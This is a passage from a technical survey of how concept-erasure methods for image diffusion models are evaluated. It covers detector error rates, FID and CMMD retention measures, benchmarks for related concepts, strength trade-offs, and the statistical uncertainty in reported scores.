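Two numbers describe a detector's errors. Its *sensitivity*, $\text{Se}$, is the share of pictures with the target that it flags. Its *specificity*, $\text{Sp}$, is the share of pictures without the target that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose the target really appears in a share $r$ of the pictures. The detector flags $\text{Se}\cdot r$ of all pictures correctly, and it wrongly flags a share $1-\text{Sp}$ of the remaining $1-r$. The reported rate $a$ is the sum:

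$$a=\text{Se}\cdot r+(1-\text{Sp})(1-r)$$

Vision-language detectors make enough errors for this to matter. Moon and colleagues, who use such detectors in HUB, report that InternVL was right 83.2% of the time on characters and 82.5% on styles. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.83 and the target really appears in 5% of the pictures, the reported rate is

$$0.83\times0.05+0.17\times0.95=0.203$$

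or about 20%. Around four in five of the flagged pictures are false alarms. The error is largest for good erasure methods, because almost all their pictures lack the target and each one is a chance for a false alarm. Even a perfect erasure would score 17%.

Accuracy alone is not enough to correct for this. On a test set that is half positive, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.96 also has an accuracy of 83%, but it would report the same 5% as 7%. With the two numbers swapped, it would report 33%. If a study gives both, a reader can estimate the true rate by solving the formula for $r$:

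$$r=\frac{a-(1-\text{Sp})}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}$$

The combined test of Xiang and colleagues has a sensitivity of 0.789 and a specificity of 1, so dividing its detection rate by 0.789 corrects for the pictures it misses. On ordinary prompts, the test found explicit anatomy in 35.6% of the unedited model's pictures, which becomes 45.1% after correction. NudeNet alone flagged 94.1% of the same cases. Missed pictures therefore explain only a small part of the gap. The rest comes from NudeNet's false alarms and the combined test's narrower definition of nudity.

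If a detector makes errors at the same rate for every method, it shrinks the gaps between methods but keeps their order. The difference between two reported rates is

$$a_1-a_2=(\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)(r_1-r_2)$$

If a detector's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.83, a true gap of ten percentage points between two erasure methods appears as 6.6 points. The measured order of the methods is still correct as long as sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.

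A detector's error rates depend on what the edited model draws instead of the target. If the combined test is right that neither SalUn nor VisualErase produced any explicit pictures under UnlearnDiffAtk, then NudeNet's false alarm rate was 13.4% for SalUn and 30.5% for VisualErase, and the whole difference between their scores is detector error. This problem remains even if a study uses one detector for every method or corrects every score with the same two error rates, so a tester needs to check a sample of each edited model's pictures by hand.

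### Detectors for faces, styles and objects

Detectors also give false alarms for other targets. Xiang and colleagues erased Taylor Swift and scored the result with the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, a face-recognition program that many of these papers use. Across three attacks, the program identified eight of the resulting pictures as her. The researchers print all eight and say none looks like her. They did not publish a numerical comparison for tench because they found that a standard classifier labeled fishing scenes, blurred objects and generic fish as tench.

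The same program also helped make the training data. For each photograph of Swift, the researchers created versions with another face and used the celebrity detector to check that she was no longer recognizable. The edited model therefore learned from pictures that the detector had already passed, which could help it pass that detector's test. A different face-recognition program would give a more independent test.

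Styles are even harder to judge, as results for Van Gogh show. Jain and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a vision-language model, to name the style of each picture. Xiang and colleagues used a classifier trained to choose among 129 styles. The table shows how often each detector still recognised Van Gogh's style in pictures made from ordinary prompts for it.

| Judge | Unedited model | CA | ESD | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
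| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| Classifier with 129 styles | 76.0% | 12.0% | 2.0% | 18.0% |

ESD ranks worst of the three methods with GPT-4o as the detector and best with the classifier. The detector may not be the only cause, because the two groups used different prompts and Jain and colleagues specify the ESD-x variant. But differences between the detectors could produce such a gap. A classifier with 129 options can assign a slightly altered picture to a similar painter, so the style counts as erased, while a vision-language model may still name Van Gogh because of a few swirls or sunflowers.

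There is no agreed definition of violence. A common detector for it, Q16, uses CLIP to classify a picture as inappropriate or not. With Q16, Jain and colleagues measured attack success rates of 99.6% for the unedited model and 50.0% for their method. They describe these numbers as indicative only, because violence is loosely defined and detectors judge it unreliably.

### Vision-language models as judges

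A vision-language model can judge things that a fixed classifier can't, because a tester describes the target in words. The same model can check for a new cartoon character or for nudity, and the tester can also ask it whether the picture still makes sense.

Kil and colleagues argue that NudeNet and Q16 often classify meaningless noise as safe. To catch incoherent pictures, they use Qwen3-VL-8B to label each picture as safe, partial violation, full violation or not relevant. For nudity, "not relevant" means that no person is visible. Their safety rate is the share of pictures labelled safe or partial violation.

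The extra label makes a large difference to RECE's ranking. On 79 adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell, RECE had no full violations, the best result of the 12 edited models. But 45.6% of its pictures were labeled not relevant, so its safety rate was 54.4%, which puts it eighth.

Some of those pictures may not deserve to count as failures. Jain and colleagues point out that many adversarial prompts consist largely of random-looking words, so it isn't obvious what the model should have drawn. The label "not relevant" also covers both noise and recognisable images of the wrong scene. When Kil and colleagues looked through the pictures with that label in some further tests of their own method, all were recognisable images of something other than the requested scene. A user may mind an unexpected landscape less than a screen of noise, but both lower the safety rate equally.

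The judge's agreement with people also varies by subject. The researchers compared its labels with 1,662 judgments from 20 people. The judge agreed with people on 93.0% of the pictures for sexual content, 76.2% for shocking content and 70.0% for harassment, and the average over eight subjects was 82.6%. The average alone does not show that the judge is much less dependable for some concepts, or whether its errors are mostly missed violations or false alarms.

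Fixed classifiers need little compute, and their results are repeatable. The same release of NudeNet produces the same result for the same picture, and its known weaknesses, such as errors on bare male chests, stay the same from one study to the next. A vision-language model's answers depend on the model version and the wording of the question. A company can update or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, such as GPT-4o, and later researchers may then be unable to repeat the test. Models with downloadable weights, such as Qwen3-VL-8B, avoid this problem as long as the paper includes the exact version and the questions.

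Classifiers also have versions. Two papers both call their classifier NudeNet, but Xiang and colleagues link to the original project, while Wang and colleagues link to a copy kept by another developer.

For nudity, the best option at present is to use both NudeNet and a vision-language model. Reporting NudeNet results separately for each class allows comparison with older papers. A vision-language model can check whether the flagged pictures are explicit and whether the unflagged ones still show what the user asked for. When the two rank erasure methods differently, people need to look at the pictures, which other researchers can do only if the authors release them.

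## Measures of what the edited model has kept

Most papers check what an edited model can still generate by using FID and CLIP Score on COCO captions. These measures reliably detect when a model has broken down, but they can miss severe damage to particular concepts.

### What everyday captions can show

COCO captions describe ordinary scenes, such as people on a street or food on a table. Testers generate images from thousands of these captions to check whether the edited model's pictures still look realistic and match everyday text. They learn almost nothing about whether the model can still produce Donald Duck or Cézanne's style, because hardly any of the captions mention either.

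Averaging can hide damage even to things the captions mention. Suppose an edit ruins the model's images of sheep, sheep appear in five of 1,000 captions, and the CLIP Score on those five falls by a third. The average over all captions then falls by less than 0.2%. In EraseEval, $M_3$ (the part based on CLIP Score) would drop from 1 to about 0.998.

Most published EraseEval scores are close to 1. When Fuchi and Takagi erased objects, ten of the 11 methods scored between 0.964 and 1.000 on $M_3$, and nine scored at least 0.945 on $M_4$, which is based on CMMD. SDD clearly failed, scoring 0.365 on $M_3$ and 0 on $M_4$. SPM scored 0.811 on $M_4$, meaning its CMMD was about 19% worse than the base model's. Results were much the same for styles, copyrighted content and celebrities.

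Leaving out SDD, the scores for implicit prompts ($M_2$) ranged from 0.279 to 0.659 on the same objects, while the retention scores barely differed between methods. Fuchi and Takagi note this too, but they also conclude that every method except SDD has little effect on other concepts, which is more than a test on COCO captions can show. ESD scored above 0.99 on both retention measures for objects, but tests on concepts closely related to the target, described below, show that it does a lot of damage.

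### A better FID with worse retention

In EMMA, some edited models have a better FID than the original model. The table compares FID with the percentage of images in which each model correctly generated concepts similar to the erased one.

| Model | FID, objects (lower is better) | Similar objects kept | FID, celebrities (lower is better) | Similar celebrities kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 42.85 | 94.5% | 130.03 | 82.2% |
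| CA | 45.04 | 94.2% | 120.10 | 87.2% |
| ESD | 34.81 | 74.6% | 84.20 | 68.6% |
| UCE | 34.64 | 86.0% | 117.11 | 81.4% |
| MACE | 43.90 | 79.4% | 119.96 | 89.5% |

ESD improves the FID for objects by eight points while losing about a fifth of the similar objects. CA has the worst FID for objects and the best retention, though it also erases very little. EMMA also reports this mismatch for celebrities, art styles and brand logos, where ESD has the best FID of these four methods and the worst retention.

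The choice of pictures used to compute the FID probably explains much of this. Wei and colleagues compare 40,504 COCO photographs with pictures generated from EMMA's own prompts, including those meant to bring back the erased concept. A prompt naming a celebrity normally produces a portrait, and few COCO photographs look like that, so the unedited model has a very high FID. An edited model that draws some other scene instead can get a better FID because its failure to follow the prompt brings its pictures closer to COCO.

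A request for "an image of a toaster" tends to produce one object in the middle of the picture, while COCO photographs are often cluttered. An edit that makes the pictures busier could therefore lower the FID without helping the model draw toasters.

### Photographs or the base model's own pictures

FID against COCO photographs and FID against the base model's pictures can give very different results for the same edit, as a simplified case shows. If each picture had only one feature, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the set, the formula for FID would reduce to

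$$\text{FID}=(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$$

Suppose the photographs have a mean of 0, the base model has a mean of 0.5, an edit moves that mean to −0.5, and all the standard deviations are equal. The FID against photographs is 0.25 both before and after the edit, which looks like perfect retention, but the FID between the base model and the edited model is 1. If the edit had moved the mean to 0.2 instead, the FID against photographs would have improved to 0.04, even though the model had changed.

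HUB includes both kinds of FID, using 30,000 COCO captions and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Averaged over the target concepts, MACE had the best FID of seven methods against photographs, 13.31, compared with 13.20 for the unedited model. Against the unedited model's pictures, MACE came fifth with 4.56, and CA came first with 3.20.

Both rankings are valid. A developer who wants realistic pictures needs the comparison with photographs, while one who has promised customers that nothing else will change needs the comparison with the base model. FID against the base model also needs a baseline, because even the unedited model would score slightly above zero against its own earlier images if it were run with new random seeds.

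MACE's rank on FID measured against photographs also depends on how the scores are averaged. A separate summary by Moon and colleagues gives celebrities, styles, characters and unsafe content a quarter of the weight each, and MACE comes fifth with an average of 15.30. Its FID was 22.15 after erasing unsafe content but about 13 after erasures in each of the other categories. In the average that puts MACE first, the published figures are consistent with a weight of only 1/31 for unsafe content.

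### The number and size of the pictures

Small sets of pictures make FID look worse. A tester has to estimate the mean and covariance of each set from a sample, and random errors in those estimates add to the distance. For independent sets of $N_1$ and $N_2$ pictures, the expected squared distance between the estimated means is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_2\rVert^2=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_1)}{N_1}+\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_2)}{N_2}$$

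FID compares the mean and covariance of image features in two sets of pictures. Sampling error in the two means raises the expected FID even if both sets come from the same model, and cutting each set from 30,000 pictures to 1,000 makes this contribution 30 times larger. The covariance is even harder to estimate, because the usual Inception features have 2,048 numbers per picture, which gives the covariance matrix about 2.1 million distinct entries. An FID from 1,000 pictures is therefore not comparable with one from 30,000, even for the same model and captions.

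The pictures also have to be shrunk, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 usually makes them at 512 by 512 pixels and the Inception network normally takes inputs of 299 by 299. Some programs smooth a picture before shrinking it, while others don't and leave jagged edges, which changes the features. Wei and colleagues cite a paper about this problem, *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2022), for their FID. A study that reports only "FID on COCO" leaves out the number of pictures, the resizing method and the reference set, and any of these can shift the score.

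### What CMMD changes

FID relies on features from Inception, a network trained on ImageNet's fixed list of classes, so Fuchi and Takagi consider it a poor fit for prompts that go beyond COCO's everyday scenes. CMMD uses CLIP features, which cover a much wider range of subjects.

FID gives a distance of zero for any two sets of images whose features have the same mean and covariance, even if the features differ in other ways, while CMMD compares their whole distributions. Researchers can also estimate CMMD without the upward bias that small samples cause in FID, which is partly why Fuchi and Takagi used only 1,000 captions for each edited model.

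Using CLIP to score the images carries some risk, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder. Fuchi and Takagi avoided that particular encoder in their tests. A bigger limitation is that CMMD is still one average over whatever pictures the tester supplies. On COCO captions, it can miss the loss of Donald Duck as easily as FID can, so testers need different prompts to find that kind of damage.

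### Tests on close relatives of the target

Four benchmarks directly test prompts for related concepts, and they choose those concepts in different ways. EMMA uses the five concepts that ChatGPT listed as most similar to each target. Wei and colleagues compared these with random concepts from the same domain (15 for objects).

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, introduced EraseBench, which has more than 100 concepts and covers four kinds of relation:

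- objects that look alike, such as a cat and a tiger
- artists with similar styles, such as Van Gogh and Cézanne
- members of a larger group, such as a goldfish and a koi
- things that people often name together, such as the sun and the moon

They tested five methods with at least ten prompts per concept and ten pictures per prompt, and used CLIP to classify the results.

HUB's test of "pinpoint-ness" uses WordNet, a database of English words. For each target, Moon and colleagues pick the 100 words with the highest CLIP scores, generate ten pictures of each word, and report the share of pictures that show what the word names.

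*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEE, a benchmark that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. In one branch, "vehicle" is at the top, "car" and "bus" are below it, and "small red car" is below "car". The benchmark covers 79 COCO objects, each with 64 combinations of size, colour and material, giving 5,056 prompts. Erasing a concept should also remove everything below it in the hierarchy and leave the rest unchanged.

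The table shows the percentage of pictures in which the model correctly drew the concepts it was meant to keep. For SEE, it gives the results with CLIP as the judge.

| Concepts to keep | Unedited | UCE | MACE | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random objects (Wei and colleagues) | 94.4 | 93.4 | 91.6 | 87.8 |
| Similar objects (Wei and colleagues) | 94.5 | 86.0 | 79.4 | 74.6 |
| Similar objects (Amara and colleagues) | 85.0 | 82.7 | 66.4 | 65.9 |
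| Similar artists (Amara and colleagues) | 69.0 | 61.0 | 49.2 | 40.3 |
| Things named together (Amara and colleagues) | 88.5 | 86.1 | 70.7 | 70.6 |
| 100 nearby words (Moon and colleagues) | 59.2 | 53.5 | 30.6 | 26.0 |
| Everything outside the erased branch (Saha and colleagues) | 92.2 | 66.9 | 55.5 | 53.9 |

The methods differ far more on words close to the erased concept than on COCO captions. In EraseEval's tests on objects, UCE, MACE and ESD were within 0.012 of each other on both general measures. In HUB, UCE keeps 90% of what the unedited model could draw from the nearby words, while MACE keeps 52% and ESD 44%. MACE's celebrity results show the same contrast within HUB alone. Its FID against photographs was 12.98, slightly better than the unedited model's, but its pinpoint-ness score was 0.241, half the unedited model's 0.482.

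UCE leads on preservation partly because it erases less. In EraseBench's test of similar objects, CLIP still recognised 41.8% of the erased objects after UCE, compared with 15.6% after MACE.

Some of the losses in HUB are surprising. After erasing Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character, the researchers asked each model for a banana. The unedited model drew a banana in eight of ten pictures, compared with four for MACE, two for ESD and one for Receler. In one published example from MACE, the banana was no longer yellow.

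SEE's low scores should be read with some caution. SEE and EMMA use the same 79 objects, both have results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and their unedited models score about the same. But MACE keeps 91.6% of random objects in EMMA and only 55.5% of the concepts in SEE. Closeness to the target can't explain the whole gap, because most of the SEE concepts are also unrelated to the target. SEE's longer prompts, such as one for a small red wooden car, may be harder for an edited model to follow, and the two benchmarks also use different targets and classifiers.

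Pictures of a concept can also get worse while the concept remains recognisable. After erasing "cat", Amara and colleagues scored pictures of related animals with a model trained on human ratings of image flaws (higher is better). The unedited model scored 87.7 and UCE scored 72.4. MACE scored slightly higher than UCE, at 73.5, although UCE is much better at keeping related objects recognisable. Eleven people who compared 50 pairs of pictures also preferred the unedited model's to UCE's, for both overall quality and lack of distortion.

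Saha and colleagues also found that erasing an object makes its attributes more likely to appear on other objects in the picture. They erased an object such as a couch and then asked for a blue couch and a potted plant. With prompts like this, the second object took on the first one's attribute in 35% of the unedited model's pictures and in 52% to 61% after erasure. A detector that looks only for a potted plant would count a blue plant as successful retention.

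### Letting a language model choose the neighbours

A fixed benchmark is no help to someone who wants to erase a concept it doesn't include. Yeats, Hannan and colleagues (2025) built a tool for this situation, autoeval-dmun, which they describe in *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge*. It prompts a language model three times for ten concepts near the target and merges the lists. The language model then ranks the concepts by closeness to the target three times, each time from a shuffled list, and the tool keeps the ten with the best average rank.

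The tool measures damage to each concept as the KID between 30 pictures from the base model and 30 from the edited one. It then calculates the Spearman correlation between the ranking of concepts by closeness and their ranking by damage. In the tests on "Formula 1 car", closer concepts tended to show more damage, and more capable language models produced rankings that matched the damage better. In another test, ESD removed Mickey Mouse, and Donald Duck, Goofy and Winnie the Pooh were damaged most.

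This evidence is useful but limited. With ten concepts, a correlation weaker than about 0.65 could easily arise by chance, and KID is noisy with only 30 pictures. SEE tested on a much larger scale and also found that edited models did worse on the concepts closest to the target.

The tool makes it easy to test a new target, but different language models may choose different neighbours, which would make two studies hard to compare. Researchers can avoid this by publishing their list of neighbours and testing every method on it.

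### How two papers can both report good retention

Suppose one paper proposes MACE and tests it on random objects, while another proposes UCE and tests it on objects similar to the erased concept. Based on EMMA's results, the first paper would report that MACE keeps 91.6% and the second that UCE keeps 86.0%. Both could fairly claim good retention, and a reader comparing the numbers would conclude that MACE keeps more.

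UCE scores higher than MACE on both tests, with 93.4% against 91.6% on random objects and 86.0% against 79.4% on similar ones. The scores differ more between the two sets of objects than between the two methods. MACE scores only 2.8 points below the unedited model on random objects but 15.1 points below it on similar ones. The unedited model draws both sets equally well, so the larger drop is not explained by similar objects being harder to draw.

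The size of this gap also depends on the domain. For celebrities, MACE scores almost the same on random and similar people (89.9% and 89.5%). A paper that tested only celebrities could therefore report that MACE preserves similar concepts, while a paper that tested only objects could report the opposite.

### Whether losing a relative is a fault

Some spillover follows from how the methods work. Suppose UCE erases one concept $c_e$ and replaces it with $c^*$, and the concepts it has to preserve are spread evenly in every direction, so that $\sum_P c_jc_j^{\top}=\lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The closed-form solution then changes the output for any other text vector $c$ by

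$$(W-W^{\text{old}})\,c=\frac{c_e^{\top}c}{\lVert c_e\rVert^2+\lambda}\;W^{\text{old}}(c^*-c_e)$$

The edit moves every concept in the same direction as the target, by an amount that depends on how similar the concept's vector is to the target's. If all the vectors have the same length, a related concept whose cosine similarity to the target is 0.8 moves 80% as far as the target, and an unrelated one with a similarity of 0.1 moves 10% as far. Real lists of preserved concepts are never as regular as this example, and fine-tuning methods have no such formula, but the calculation shows why a method that edits text vectors tends to harm concepts similar to the target the most.

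A developer can partly protect related concepts by adding them to the list of concepts to preserve. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added animals such as tigers and panthers to that list, images of the other animals improved but still had visible flaws. As the list grew, cats gradually reappeared in the model's images.

A loss that is hard to avoid can still be a fault, depending on what the user asked to remove. Someone who erases "cat" presumably wants kittens to disappear too, but losing tigers would be damage, as would losing bananas when erasing "Pikachu". SEE makes this distinction explicit for its objects, since erasing "car" should remove red cars and leave buses alone. Testers who choose neighbours automatically need to check for synonyms of the target, or they may count a successful erasure as damage.

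Styles have no such hierarchy. Amara and colleagues found that erasing Degas also changed pictures in the style of Mary Cassatt, another painter in the Impressionist circle. An edit that removed everything recognisable as Degas would probably also remove some of Cassatt's style, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is too much.

After ESD erased unsafe content, the pinpoint-ness score in HUB fell from 0.609 to 0.124. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on which related concepts the model lost, so readers can judge it only if a paper reports results for each one it tested.

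## Models, settings and chance behind a reported score

Two studies can use the same concept, prompts, detector and retention test and still report different scores for the same method, because scores also depend on the strength at which the method is run, the base model, the code and chance.

### The curve behind a single score

Most erasure methods have a setting that controls how strongly they erase, even if it is only the number of training steps. The earlier results for ESD at $\eta = 1$, 3 and 10 are three points on one curve of erasure against retention. Papers usually report one point per method, and the choice of point can determine which method scores better.

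Which of two erasure methods scores better can depend on how strongly each is applied. In a hypothetical example, method A at a mild setting leaves the target in 30% of pictures and keeps 95% of related concepts. At a medium setting the figures are 15% and 88%, and at a strong one 5% and 55%. Method B keeps 85%, 80% and 72% of related concepts when the target remains in the same shares of pictures. A comparison at 15% would therefore favor A, but one at 5% would favor B. If each method runs at its developers' default setting, the comparison may mostly reflect how cautious the developers were.

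Chatthee and colleagues plot curves instead of single points in their main comparison, varying one setting of their own method and the strength of each older method where it can be adjusted. Their tables of results under attack, though, have one row per method.

Curves also depend on the settings that stay fixed. Chatthee and colleagues chose two other settings of their method from 30 combinations, using a validation set of celebrities who don't appear in the main test. The older methods kept their recommended values for everything except strength. Methods that need a list of concepts to preserve, such as UCE, received only the anchor, such as "person". This keeps the test concepts off the list, but a developer using UCE would normally supply a longer one.

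The choice of scenes to preserve during erasure can greatly affect the measured damage to related concepts. In *I-CARE* (2026), a methodology for studying such damage, Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas erased "football field" with SPARE, a fine-tuning method, and varied only the scenes it was trained to preserve. The CLIP Score for indoor tennis courts fell by 6.3 points with the default scenes, 1.6 with sports scenes only and 15.6 with no sports scenes. Using only sports scenes didn't weaken the erasure, since the score for football fields fell by 15.2 points, compared with 9.9 with the default scenes. This was one concept and one method, but a reader's estimate of the damage SPARE does would depend heavily on which of the three runs they saw.

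### Equalizing methods before comparing them

I-CARE recommends adjusting methods until they erase about equally well before comparing the damage they do, a step it calls *equalization*. Benitez Pereira and colleagues tried this with UCE, SPARE and MUNBa. They erased 300 concepts one at a time (100 people, 100 scenes and 100 dog breeds), which required 900 edited models and 360,000 pictures.

For people and scenes, the settings were tuned by hand to make the changes in CLIP Score as similar as possible across the methods. For dog breeds, each method used its own best settings. The methods differed less on people and scenes than on breeds, but their averages were still far apart on both erasure and retention. MUNBa did much more damage than the other two methods throughout.

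The tuning was also a flawed way to test for damage, because the researchers tried to match the change in CLIP Score across methods on the concepts to keep as well as on the erased ones. If they had fully succeeded, they would have removed part of the difference they wanted to measure. Matching the methods on erasure alone would avoid this.

They also disclose a mistake that makes the effect of equalization harder to judge. Pictures from before and after an erasure should have shared a random seed, but for people and scenes they did not. The team noticed after generating those pictures and corrected the mistake only for dog breeds, because generation takes so much computing. People and scenes are also the two equalized sets, so comparing them with dog breeds mixes the effects of tuning, seeds and subject.

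Matched seeds reduce noise because the two pictures start from the same point. If each picture's score has variance $\sigma^2$ and the scores before and after have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{before}-\text{after})=2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

With a correlation of 0.75, the variance is $0.5\sigma^2$. With unrelated seeds, the correlation is about zero and the variance is $2\sigma^2$, four times as large. For CLIP Score, this mostly adds noise. Measures that compare pictures pixel by pixel are affected more, because changing the seed would make even two pictures from the unedited model look very different.

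### A possible limit on every method

Better tuning may not be enough to get both strong erasure and strong retention. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that some damage is unavoidable when a model represents two concepts in overlapping ways. (This is a different group from the one behind *ScaleErasure*.)

They consider the internal activations that a model produces when it draws a concept. The *entanglement coefficient* $\kappa$ is the fraction of the target's region of activations that other concepts also occupy. Suppose that after an edit no prompt produces the target with a probability above $\varepsilon$, and let $\gamma$ be a bound on how far the edit moves the activations for other concepts, on average. The theorem states that

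$$\gamma\ \ge\ \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

where $L$ limits how much the probability of drawing a concept can change when the activations move by one unit.

The proof starts with a prompt that always produced a horse before the edit and now does so with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The probability has fallen by at least $1-\varepsilon$, so the activations must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. A share $\kappa$ of the horse's region also belongs to other concepts, so the edit moves the activations for those concepts too.

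The second step needs an extra, strong assumption about how prompts are spread over these regions. Other concepts may share 80% of the horse's region, but that doesn't mean 80% of prompts for other things fall inside it, and prompts for castles probably don't. The result is therefore more convincing for concepts closely related to the target than for everything else the model can draw. It also gives only a minimum for how far the activations move. Experiments are needed to show whether pictures get worse, because activations can move without making a picture of a donkey any worse.

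Wang and colleagues tested 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five targets: dog, bear, horse, cat and castle. The table shows averages for seven of the methods. Higher is better in both columns, and the unedited model scores 100 on related concepts.

| Method | Target absent when the prompt names it | Related concepts kept |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| SEOT (edits text vectors) | 82.6 | 85.1 |
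| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| TRUST (fine-tunes selected neurons) | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| CPE (adds attention gates) | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 56.1 |
| STEREO (trains against attacks) | 99.8 | 18.0 |

No method scored both above 90 on erasure and above 80 on related concepts. TRUST came close, and its score on related concepts varied enough between targets that a different set of five targets might have raised it above 80.

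Some methods are better than others despite the limit. For eight of the 13, another method does at least as well on both averages and better on one. For example, SEOT beats ESD on both, and CPE beats RECE. One of the eight, SLD, leaks least on prompts that suggest the target without naming it, but most of the other seven seem to lose more than the limit requires.

The experiments also support a link between overlap and damage. The estimated $\kappa$ is 0.27 for castle and 0.81 for horse, so the theorem's minimum is three times higher for horse. After erasure with STEREO, the activations for related concepts had moved by 75.9 units for castle and 233.4 for horse, also about three times as far. The two ratios may match so closely partly by luck, because the estimate for castle rises to 0.77 when the researchers measure it earlier in the denoising process. They rely on the ranking of the targets,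 which is more stable.

In pictures, STEREO kept 32% of related concepts after erasing "castle" but under 2% after erasing "dog". However, the related concepts for dog include "puppy" and "labrador", and those for horse include "foal" and "mare". Erasing dogs should remove labradors too, so the study counts some successful erasure as damage, most clearly for the animals with the highest overlap. With five more targets, including fish, trees and cars, average retention across four methods fell only from 65.0 to 58.8 as overlap rose.

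The trade-off curve thus depends on both the method and the target. A paper on erasing castles will tend to report a better balance than one on erasing dogs, even if both use the same method at the same strength.

### The base model and the code

The curve also changes with the base model. Wang and colleagues applied ESD to the newer generators SDXL and FLUX. On SDXL, ESD kept 77.1% of related concepts when "dog" was erased. On FLUX, it kept between 35.6% and 40.5% for each of dog, cat and castle, while preserving unrelated concepts almost fully. The base model can also change which concepts are harder to erase. Castle overlaps with other concepts much less than cat does in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but slightly more in SDXL.

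Running an old method on a new architecture usually means rewriting part of it, so these comparisons change the code along with the model. Code can differ even when the base model is the same. Fuchi and Takagi ran all 11 methods in EraseEval on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and chose only methods with open-source code, which removes one source of variation. Chatthee and colleagues used the official code for ESD, MACE, DUO and STEREO, but rewrote CA on top of ESD's code, so a poor score for CA in their comparison could reflect the method or the rewrite. For SUMA, they combined its developers' code for one stage with code based on STEREO's for the other.

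A case from image classifiers shows how much a small coding difference can matter. *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2026) reports an error in the published code for SSD, a method that weakens the parameters most important to the data it should forget. SSD should square each example's gradient and then average the squares, but the code averaged the gradients within each batch before squaring them. For two examples in a batch with gradients of 1 and −1, the code gives 0 instead of 1.

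Lanyon and colleagues corrected the error and kept the other settings. In tests that removed a whole class, the typical spread between training runs in accuracy on that class rose from about 0.3 percentage points to about 21. The corrected version may need new settings, which they did not look for. Still, two papers could both report results for "SSD" but use programs that behave very differently.

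### One baseline, several numbers

The entanglement study adds a third result to the two conflicting ones for ESD on animals described earlier. All three studies used Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Study | Pictures that still show the target after ESD | How the study judged them |
|---|---|---|
| Fuchi and Takagi | 100% for cat and for dog | a captioning model and a detector must both find the target |
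| Weng and colleagues | 31.3% for cat, 22.7% for dog | one detector, on five short prompts |
| Wang and colleagues (the entanglement study) | 19.3% on average for four animals and a castle | CLIP must pick the target from 65 concepts |

The rules for judging probably explain part of the low figure in the last row. CLIP's 65 options include the related concepts because the study also uses CLIP to check whether those survive. If an edited model draws a dog and CLIP labels it "labrador", the study counts the dog as erased. The judging rule can't explain the high figure in the first row, since requiring two models to agree makes a detection less likely. The prompts or the training of ESD are more likely causes.

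The differences in STEREO's results for nudity are easier to explain. Under the attack UnlearnDiffAtk, Chatthee and colleagues report a success rate of 8%, while Xiang and colleagues, in the study of detectors described earlier, report 25.4% with NudeNet alone and 0% with their stricter combined test. The choice of judge changed the score by 25 points within one paper, so it could easily account for the 17-point gap between the two papers. Chatthee and colleagues also used NudeNet, but with a label set taken from another study. Only running both papers' judges on the same pictures would show whether the choice of judge explains the gap.

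### How far chance can move a rate

Chatthee and colleagues generated 100 pictures of each erased concept and reported the share in which a detector found it. If the true rate is $p$ and the $n$ pictures are independent, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A rate of 10% measured on 100 pictures has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Suppose a second method scores 16% on 100 pictures, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{3^2+3.7^2}\approx4.7$ points, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −3 to 15 points. The second method could be much worse than the first or slightly better. If the true rates were 10% and 16%, a tester would need roughly 490 pictures per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

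Perfect scores are uncertain too. A method with a true failure rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of producing no failures in 100 pictures. A table that lists one method at 0% and another at 1% therefore gives almost no reason to prefer the first.

Averaging over several concepts reduces the effect of chance on a score. Chatthee and colleagues used four targets each for celebrities, styles and characters or products, so the average for each category is based on 400 pictures, and a rate of 10% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. This standard error includes only the chance variation in pictures of those four targets, and another four celebrities could be easier or harder to erase.

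The calculation also assumes that each picture is a fresh test, which isn't true of pictures from the same prompt, as the earlier comparison of one prompt with ten thousand showed. When each prompt produces $m$ pictures and their outcomes have correlation $r$, the number of independent pictures to which the set is equivalent is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

If a study generates 20 pictures from each of five prompts, and results from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 100 pictures give about as much information as 15 independent ones. At a rate of 10%, the standard error is almost 8 percentage points, compared with 3 if all 100 were independent.

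How much the choice of prompts matters depends on how different the prompts are. For ten scenes, Benitez Pereira and colleagues compared a single prompt with ten variants, such as the same scene at night or in snow, and found little change in the average damage. All the variants named the scene, so the test does not cover prompts that avoid the name.

Shared prompts and seeds can make a comparison between methods more precise. Suppose a study tests two methods on the same 100 prompt-and-seed pairs, and one fails on 10 and the other on 16. If the first method's 10 failures are all among the second's 16, their results differ on six pairs, all in favour of the first. Two equally good methods would produce a split that lopsided about 3% of the time. If none of the failures overlap, the results differ on 26 pairs, split 10 to 16, and equally good methods would produce a gap at least that large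 about a third of the time. Readers can run this check only if a paper releases its results for each pair.

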